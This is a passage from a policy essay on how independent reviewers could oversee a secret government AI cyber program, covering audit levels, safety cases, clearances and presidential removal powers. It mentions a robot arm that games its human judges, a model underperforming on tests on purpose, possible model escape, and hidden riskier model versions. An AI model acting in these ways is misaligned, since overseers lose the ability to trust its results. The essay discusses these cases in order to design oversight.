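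The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced companies.

The cyber project should aim for level 3. At level 1 the auditors mostly believe what the developers tell them, and at level 2 they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, which is a strong assumption about a secret program with a promised delivery date. Money should not be an obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is far less than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board costs.

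Classification causes more trouble. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can assess a system correctly and still misjudge the organization, for instance because they studied a well-behaved main model while a riskier version was running elsewhere. In a secret program, the reviewers might not be cleared to know that the riskier version existed.

The proposed remedy is to account for all of an organization's computing power, so that a hidden training run would show up as a gap in the records. But the agency could explain the gap by saying the missing computers belonged to a different secret program, and the reviewers could not check this without access to that program. At least one of them, or an official who does not answer to the agency, would need access to every program that shares the data centers.

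Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A classified program would nearly always have a justification, because its managers could say that the reviewers had no need to know. A statute could require reviewers to count missing evidence against the program whatever the reason for withholding it.

The plan also depends partly on customers, investors and insurers who prefer companies that pass audits, and a secret program may have none of these. At level 4, auditors may need security clearances. If the agency under review controlled those clearances, it could choose its own auditors.

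Technology may eventually help reviewers test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Reviewers don't want developers to see their test questions and train the model on them, and developers don't want to hand over the weights. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both the questions and the weights, but so far only with small systems that were not in regular use.

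### Safety cases at each checkpoint

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards that would operate inside a government project. The technical staff would have to present a safety case to the board before the project began training a model, moved it to the next phase of training, used it internally or expanded its permissions. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority, and a separate team would estimate the chance of each serious outcome before the next checkpoint.

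This would make an outside reviewer's job more manageable. The developers would have to argue in writing that the next step was safe, and the reviewer could look for the weakest assumption and ask for the evidence behind it. The safety case for the cyber model, for example, might assume that operators would notice within five minutes if the model attacked the wrong computer, and the reviewer could ask whether anyone had measured how long they take.

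Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examines technical disputes. In the AGI project, a stand-in could represent the objector, who would remain anonymous and could appeal.

Anonymity would be hard to keep in a classified program. If only twelve people know about a model, their managers can probably guess who objected to it. The law might not protect that person either. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nobody has tested whether the federal whistleblower statute covers the use of such a channel. The law does protect contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that may be hard to show for a model that has not yet done anything wrong.

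The larger difficulty is that, as Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025, nobody knew how to produce a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse sensibly concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause, but the prospect of a pause would put the board under great pressure to accept a weaker argument. A secret project could lower its standard without outsiders knowing that the standard existed, whereas they have some chance of noticing when a public company breaks a promise to pause.

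### What three outsiders managed in six days

The best recent evidence about outside review comes from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, to examine how the models had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

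They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the models' work. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It published its 91-page analysis about six weeks after the incident. The analysis is encouraging for supporters of outside review because three people who had not built the models produced a detailed account of a very complicated failure.

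The terms were also quite restrictive. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the company's own investigation, and it could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction.

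METR has said a thorough investigation would take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The limits on the August review mattered because the training incidents it left out might have helped explain where the behavior came from.

Reviewers of a classified program would have just as much to read and would probably want AI assistance too. They would need a model that runs on the program's secure computers, and it should not be the one they are reviewing. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers so they can use one company's model to check another's. Reviewers could also use the second company's model.

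Outside reviewers can be given access to unreleased models. For a METR report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. But these companies had agreed to take part, and reviewers of a secret program could not count on the same cooperation.

### Reactors, spacecraft and models

Nuclear reviewers have agreed standards to work from. Reactor designers must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, as Hastings-Woodhouse explains. AI has no accepted equivalent standard for the chance that a model escapes. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits that were detailed enough to use, and no agreement on how much a model must change before it needs another review.

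Engineers also know many of the ways reactors and spacecraft fail. Fires, leaks and worn seals leave physical traces, and an experienced inspector knows where to look. An AI model's failure, by contrast, can look like success. CNAS describes researchers who tried to teach a robot arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

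An inspector at Los Alamos can walk around the plutonium building, but an AI model is a set of files that someone can copy to another data center overnight. Reviewers can still visit the data centers and check what the computers are doing. A model is also easier to experiment on than a spacecraft. NASA could not reasonably crash a shuttle as a test, but reviewers can run a model thousands of times, changing one detail each time.

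The pace of change is the most serious difference. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They would assess slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and incidents when they happened, and monitor automatically whatever changed daily. This approach would suit a classified program and would require reviewers on site, like the Safety Board's resident inspectors. Mark and Scher see a similar advantage in the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs in successive stages, which makes regulators less likely to be surprised by a new danger after approval. The speed of AI is a good argument against relying on reviewers who visit four times a year, but a much weaker one against reviewers who work on site.

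Reactor safety was once a young science too. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers said they did not know enough to be sure that the reactor near Detroit was safe, and AI reviewers might often have to say the same about a model. That answer would be honest and useful if the rules required the program to show that its model was safe before going ahead.

### Finding the reviewers

The cyber project might need only six or eight reviewers, but they would be hard to find quickly. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with security clearances, reports that contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. At that rate, a researcher who applied in early December 2026 would get an answer in early August 2027, by which time the model could already be on live networks. A first Secret clearance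 takes 197 days, so seeking that instead would not help much.

Some official figures look better because they measure less. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for Top Secret investigations, but that figure omits the slowest tenth of cases and the time before and after the investigation. The number of pending investigations rose from a low of 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The council, which oversees reform of the vetting system, estimates from incomplete data that about 80 percent of workers can start before their vetting is complete. However, a reviewer who started early might not have access to any classified material.

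Figures from the intelligence agencies may be less reliable. According to GAO, a 2023 inspector general's review found that several intelligence organizations had not accurately recorded or reported how long clearances took. A reviewer would also need admission to any special access program involved. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which excludes many of the field's researchers.

CNAS suggests clearing experts in advance and keeping them on standby through the government's existing contracts with AI developers. That would remove most of the delay and makes sense for an emergency in which the government needs technical help, but it is less suitable for outside review because the standby experts might work for the contractor that trained the model. The government could instead clear several dozen people from universities and nonprofits before any project needed them. Brundage and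 colleagues also see academia as a promising source, since many graduate students and professors already have much of the technical skill and could learn auditing.

Pay is another obstacle. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Brundage and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors, as a model for a body that could pay more than the government does. Congress could give an AI review board the same freedom. Professors might also accept modest pay for part-time work, as JASON's members do, but someone else would have to cover the days when they were teaching.

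The shares create a conflict of interest even after a researcher has left the company. A critical report could lose the researcher money if that company trained the secret model, or might be profitable if a competitor did. Employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under review and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

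A large secret project would make the shortage worse. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might draft many or even most of the companies' employees into a centralized effort, leaving fewer experts outside to review it.

Officials may also distrust people who have worked for AI companies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing office. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over ties to Anthropic. The department was vaguer, thanking Burns and saying it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center evaluates models from Burns's former employers, so a concern about conflicts of interest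 would have been reasonable. But excluding everyone with such a background would leave the government with very few reviewers who had trained a frontier model.

Laboratory staff could therefore do some of the work but should not run the review. A former OpenAI researcher, for example, could examine whether the cyber model had deliberately underperformed on some tests. A lead reviewer with no shares in an AI company would choose the questions and sign the findings. The contractor's current employees should answer the reviewers' questions, in private if they wish, but should not be on the team.

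## Whether a reviewer can stay independent and be heeded

Suppose the reviewers of that secret cyber model know enough to judge it and decide it isn't ready for live networks. The agency's head has promised it to commanders by June, the President wants it, and hardly anyone outside the program knows it exists. The reviewers need to be able to object without losing their jobs, and the agency needs some reason to listen.

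Supporters of outside review think Congress can write a statute that keeps a reviewer independent and makes sure it is heeded. Skeptics expect a President who wants a program to go ahead to dismiss or ignore anyone in the way. A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling strengthened the skeptics' case. The Court held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and its reasoning covers most officials who can give binding orders. Congress may still be able to give some job protection to reviewers who only advise, but it probably can't give one body both a veto and secure jobs.

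### Appointments, terms and budgets

The President appoints the heads of federal agencies, usually with the Senate's consent. Congress may let department heads appoint lower-ranking officials, but legislators cannot appoint anyone who carries out the law. They can narrow the President's choice, for example by limiting how many board members may come from one party.

Staggered fixed terms keep a President from replacing a whole board by waiting a few months. But they help only if someone fills the empty seats, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum even though its members had fixed terms.

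Reviewers also need money that the program's supporters can't easily cut off. When the Pentagon cancelled JASON's contract competition in 2019, it had to give almost no explanation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects nearly all of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, although Congress still has to approve the spending. Congress could similarly set aside a fixed share of a secret AI program's budget for its reviewers. The amount would have to stay secret too, because anyone who knew both the amount and the percentage could calculate the program's budget.

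Reviewers of secret work are also vulnerable because they need clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left decisions about who gets a clearance almost entirely to the executive branch. A President who could not dismiss a reviewer might still end the reviewer's work by revoking their clearance. Congress could try to give board members access by virtue of their office, as its own members have, but the executive branch would probably challenge that in court.

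### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

For 91 years, the main legal support for independent commissions came from a lawsuit over an official's back pay. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, to resign, and dismissed him when he refused. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

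In 1926, the Supreme Court ruled that a President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it unanimously sided with the executor, holding that members of the Federal Trade Commission were different because their work was more like that of a legislature or a court. Dozens of agencies gained similar protections against removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

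In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed the 1935 decision. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who needs subordinates to use it. He argued that voters can hold the President responsible for those subordinates only if the President can dismiss them. The Court concluded that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. It overruled anything left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that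 Congress created the first modern independent agency in 1887.

Roberts's argument about accountability is fairly strong against a body that could stop an AI program. If reviewers blocked a model the military badly needed, voters could not remove them, and the President could say the decision belonged to someone else. The argument is much weaker against reviewers who only report what they find, because the President would still make every decision and would have better information.

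The Court left some room for that distinction. In a part of the opinion that five justices supported, Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power. He cited an earlier case on powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may simply help Congress legislate. An AI review board that investigated, reported to Congress and gave no orders would be most likely to fit that description. If the board could also issue subpoenas or set binding reporting requirements, as the Safety Board can, its members' protection would be easier to challenge.

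Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the reviewers in the legislative branch. The President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who runs GAO and serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give the Comptroller General power to carry out laws, because Congress can remove that officer. Reviewers at GAO could therefore criticize a training run but not stop it. They might also struggle to get access, because GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence, which could well include an AI program at the NSA.

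The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to respond to *Slaughter*, such as requiring a quorum before an agency can act. The Senate could then disable the agency by refusing to confirm nominees. This is useful against a regulator that the President controls but makes no sense for a watchdog, since a President who dislikes being watched would welcome the loss of its oversight.

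### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has come closer than any of the four models to publicly judging a secret program as a whole. Its members hold clearances and review counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy and civil liberties rather than safety. An AI board would also have to obtain classified information from the same agencies and publish what it could.

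Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, and put it inside the White House. In 2007 White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned. Congress then made the board a separate agency within the executive branch, but it had no members until August 2012. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), members serve six-year terms and may stay up to a year longer.

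In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what people said. The government's legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

In its January 2014 report, the board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The law covered records relevant to a particular investigation, while the NSA was collecting nearly everything in advance in case some of it became useful. The board also reviewed about a dozen cases that the intelligence agencies had offered as successes, and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It recommended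 ending the program.

A secret AI program would need this kind of review. Officials had defended the surveillance program partly by citing results that the public could not check, and people with clearances checked them. In July the board published a second report, on Section 702, the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. The board judged that program valuable and mostly lawful, so it was not simply hostile to surveillance. At the board's request, the agencies declassified more than 100 facts for that report.

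President Obama could have ended the phone-records program immediately, but he imposed new limits on it and asked Congress to replace it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Section 215 expired on June 1, and the next day Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order for specific ones. The NSA stopped its bulk collection that November, 22 months after the board's report. The expiry date probably did as much as the report to force the change, because Congress had to act to keep the program.

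Congress was also not always friendly to the board. In late 2015, after the board had shown interest in reviewing drone strikes, Congress wrote into law that the board's right to information did not extend to covert action.

### The 2025 removals

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in 2018 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). They refused, and the White House dismissed them along with the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. This left the board with one member, Beth Williams, when it needs three for a quorum (EPIC, 2025).

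LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing in their *Complaint* (2025) that members could not give Congress candid advice if they feared being fired for criticizing the executive branch. The board's statute does not say that the President needs a reason to dismiss a member, so they had to argue that Congress had implied such a requirement. Their best evidence, summarized in MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025), was that Congress had given members fixed terms and deleted language saying that they served at the President's "pleasure."

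Judge Reggie Walton agreed with LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025 and ordered the board to take them back. Three D.C. Circuit judges suspended that order on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They wrote that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials. Courts had occasionally inferred such a limit, but only for officials who decide cases, and this board analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten had also warned that the board would lose its quorum. The judges rejected that argument because the Supreme Court had heard similar warnings about other agencies and still kept dismissed members out.

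The D.C. Circuit then held the appeal while it waited for the ruling in *Slaughter*. It had apparently not ruled by mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging it to protect the board. Days later, a panel of the same court was considering how *Slaughter* applied to removals at two obscure boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

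Even a complete victory would come too late for Felten, whose last possible day on the board was January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. A reviewer with a five- or six-year term can lose much of it to a lawsuit, and during that time no one oversees the program.

An AI statute should therefore state expressly that the President may dismiss reviewers only for listed reasons. The courts might strike down that protection, but without it, reviewers who challenged their dismissal would almost certainly lose. In *Slaughter*, the Court noted that in past cases it had removed an invalid protection against dismissal and left the rest of the agency's law in place. Congress would need to decide in advance whether it still wanted the board if the President could dismiss its members freely.

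Presidents also use this power on agencies that don't sue companies. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) examined what Trump's removal of every member of that bipartisan commission would mean. It appeared in July 2026, less than two weeks after *Slaughter*. The commission mostly hands out grants, sets voluntary standards and certifies voting machines.

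### A board of one

The privacy board stayed open without a quorum under a policy its members had adopted in October 2024, when they still had one. Williams explained in 2025 that the staff could keep working on projects the full board had opened, and that the board could publish the resulting reports as long as one member remained.

In April 2026, when Section 702 was due to expire under a 2024 law, the board published a staff report supporting the surveillance powers. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, saying that no one should "fall for it." Wyden pointed out that Trump had dismissed members of the board and that the only one left was a former Trump appointee. Williams, the remaining member, had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. The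 board replied that its 2024 rules allowed staff reports.

The report may well be right, since the full board also found Section 702 valuable in 2014. But that board had members from both parties who could publish dissents if they thought their colleagues had been too lenient with the NSA. In 2026 nobody was left to write a dissent, so readers had much less reason to trust the conclusion.

A President who can dismiss members can also choose which one stays. This complicates the obvious repair to the Safety Board's law, which is to let a board keep all its powers however few members remain. An AI board's law could let a single member and the staff go on inspecting, asking for documents and publishing facts, since a depleted board's warnings would still be useful. It could also require votes from members of both parties before the board declared a model safe, because a depleted board's approval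 would be very weak evidence of safety.

### From advice to a veto

Even if reviewers keep their jobs, they still have to get the agency to act. At one extreme, officials may disregard their advice, as JASON's sponsors can.

A duty to reply in public makes it more embarrassing to reject a reviewer's advice. The Energy Department had to explain in writing why it rejected the Safety Board's tritium recommendation. Similarly, the Transportation Secretary must answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes, within 90 days. An official can still say no, but has to give reasons that engineers and legislators can challenge. Most of those people will never see the reply if it is secret.

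Control of funding is a stronger tool. In 2002 reporters drew attention to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to search enormous collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. In February 2003 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on the program within 90 days or lose its funding, and the report arrived on time that May. Congress still ended most of the program in September, but it used a classified part of the spending law to keep some of the tools for use against foreign targets. Some of the research also continued under other names, and outsiders could not tell how much of the program had stopped.

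At the other extreme, a regulator such as the NRC can refuse to license a civilian power reactor or order a working plant to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for two years. An advisory board could have reported the same facts, but the owner would have decided what to do about them while the reactor kept running.

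The NRC also has an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, with up to 15 members whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. They succeeded the safety advisers who doubted the reactor near Detroit, and they still publish their reports on reactor applications. They can't block a license, but their objections are on the record when the Commission decides, and NRC staff normally answer their letters in writing.

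This combination is attractive for AI because the advisers can concentrate on whether a design is safe, while a separate body with legal authority decides what to do. But both parts depend on the President. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to limit its reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The next month he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, although the law protected commissioners in the same words that had protected Humphrey. After *Slaughter*, that protection probably no longer holds, because a body that licenses reactors plainly exercises executive power.

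### The case for and against binding power

The best argument for a veto is that advisers are easiest to ignore when their advice matters most. An agency will usually accept a recommendation that is easy to carry out, but it has the strongest reason to reject one that would delay an important project by six months. A well-argued report is no help once a model has escaped or damaged someone else's network. A veto would also give developers a reason to collect safety evidence before anyone asks for it, because they would need permission to proceed.

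Critics of binding power worry first about delay. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied to the NRC for approval of its design at the end of 2016, and the rule approving it took effect in early 2023. A rival country could pass the United States in much less time. Supporters can rightly answer that reviewers who followed a project from the beginning would be faster, and that some delay is the purpose of a review. But a President who feared losing a race would probably look for ways around the reviewers.

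Once a regulator has approved something, managers may also feel that safety has become the regulator's problem. The regulator, in turn, comes under pressure to say yes, and may be reluctant to stop dangerous work even when it has the power to. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by December 31, because they suspected cracks in parts of the reactor vessel's lid. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to let the reactor keep running.

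The third objection is that people tell less to someone who can punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many pilots and controllers were wary because the agency could take away their licenses, so in 1976 it had the reports go to NASA, which had no power over them. That system still works. An engineer on a secret AI project might likewise admit to an adviser that a test had gone badly, but not to an official who could cancel the project.

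This is a real drawback, but it applies mainly to what people volunteer. Giving the reviewer a veto doesn't make logs, test results and training records less informative, provided the reviewer has a legal right to them. A program could also have one office take confidential reports and a separate office rule on the next step.

A compromise might capture much of the benefit. Congress could forbid a classified program to take certain steps, such as connecting a model to live networks, until ten days after the reviewers reported. The agency's head could overrule their objection only by sending Congress a signed explanation. If the reviewers missed their deadline, the program could proceed, so they could not block it by stalling. In an emergency, the agency's head could act at once and explain within two days.

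The final decision would stay with an official who answers to the President, which removes much of the constitutional difficulty. Waiting periods are still lawful after *Chadha*. The reviewers would have less power than the NRC and considerably more than JASON. Anyone who overruled them would have to sign a record of the decision, and an agency head might hesitate to do that if there was a serious chance of disaster.

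### Advice without an audience

Advisers have influence largely because other people might hear them. An official who rejects a public warning has to explain the decision to reporters and legislators, and will take the blame if the warning proves correct. If the warning is secret, the official risks much less by ignoring it. Regulators and judges depend less on publicity because they can block a decision themselves, so secrecy should weaken them less than it weakens advisory bodies.

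In 1966 the NRC's advisory committee got results from the threat of publicity alone. Its members prepared a letter urging much more protection against a melting reactor core. The Atomic Energy Commission knew the committee could publish the letter and worried about what that would do to license applications, so it agreed to set up a task force on the problem. The committee held the letter back.

The privacy board's record mostly supports the argument too. The public was already arguing about the phone records program when the board's report came out, and lawmakers quoted the report while they wrote the new law. But the publicity came from Snowden's illegal leaks. The board's chairman, David Medine, had started work only days before the first stories appeared, so nobody can know whether the board would have found and exposed the program without the leaks.

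A later review, by contrast, led to no reform that outsiders could see. The board spent about five years examining XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching internet communications, and finished a classified report around the end of 2020. The public learned of the report's weaknesses mainly because LeBlanc obtained the release of a partly redacted dissent in 2021. He compared the report to a book report, complaining that his colleagues had described the program without really investigating it.

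Comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the board had different members in 2020 and a mild report would have had little effect even if it had been public. The agencies may also have made changes that remain secret. Still, secrecy made it hard for anyone outside to notice that the review was weak, and reviewers who expect no readers have less reason to be thorough.

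Judges with binding power did better in secret, at least at first. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules for phone records. Every day the agency had compared new records with a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, most of which did not meet the required legal standard. The judge was Reggie Walton, who would rule for LeBlanc and Felten 16 years later. On March 2 he barred the NSA from searching the records without the court's approval of each number, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. The NSA obeyed the restriction, which lasted until September, even though the public knew nothing about it until 2013.

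But the same court had been approving the whole program since 2006, after hearing only from the government. It did not issue a full opinion on why Section 215 allowed the program until August 2013, after the leak. The court used its binding power to enforce the program's rules quickly, but nobody argued before it that the program itself was illegal. A secret AI regulator that heard only from developers could similarly punish a laboratory for skipping a test without asking whether passing the test proved anything.

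### Substitutes for publicity

An unclassified summary is the most obvious substitute. The privacy board's report on Section 702 shows that reviewers can explain a secret program in some detail when the agencies cooperate. The blacked-out plutonium summary shows what can happen when the agency under review decides what to release. An AI law could have the reviewers write the summary and give the agency 30 days to object to particular sentences, with reasons. Someone outside the program would settle any disagreement. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel could do this, since its members come from several departments and already rule on disputes about what should stay secret. The panel belongs to the executive branch, but it would not be judging a report about itself.

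If a program is so secret that even a summary would reveal too much, the reviewers could instead publish totals for the whole government, such as how many systems they examined, how often an agency refused them access, and how often an agency head overruled them. Since 2015 the law has required the intelligence agencies to publish yearly surveillance statistics, including the number of foreigners targeted under Section 702. Readers can't judge individual cases from such figures, but a sudden rise in refusals would show legislators where to investigate.

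Mandatory reports to Congress can include classified information. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the head of an agency, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not withhold it. An AI board should have the same right, and its reports should go to whole committees and their technical aides. Even then, members of Congress might do nothing, and voters would not know that Congress had been warned.

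Automatically notifying the committees when reviewers are refused access is probably the most useful substitute, because it works before the reviewers have found anything. They would not need to prove that a model was dangerous or decide whether a dispute was worth a public fight. The committees would learn, for example, that a request from March 3 was still unanswered. At the Safety Board, eight denials had accumulated before its last member listed them for Congress in July.

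From 2010 the FBI withheld some records, including grand jury material, from the Justice Department's inspector general. In December 2014 Congress barred the department from spending money to keep records from the inspector general and required the inspector general's office to report any refusal within five days. The office reported several refusals, but in July 2015 the department's lawyers concluded that other laws still allowed the department to withhold certain records. Congress settled the matter only in December 2016, when it passed a new law.

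Two years of prompt notices and slow remedies would be useless if a model were ready for deployment. A law for classified AI could fix this by starting the ten-day waiting period only after the reviewers had received what they asked for. The agency's head could still reject an unreasonable request by signing the refusal and sending it to Congress. Otherwise, withholding a document would delay the program, so the program's managers would have a good reason to find the document quickly.
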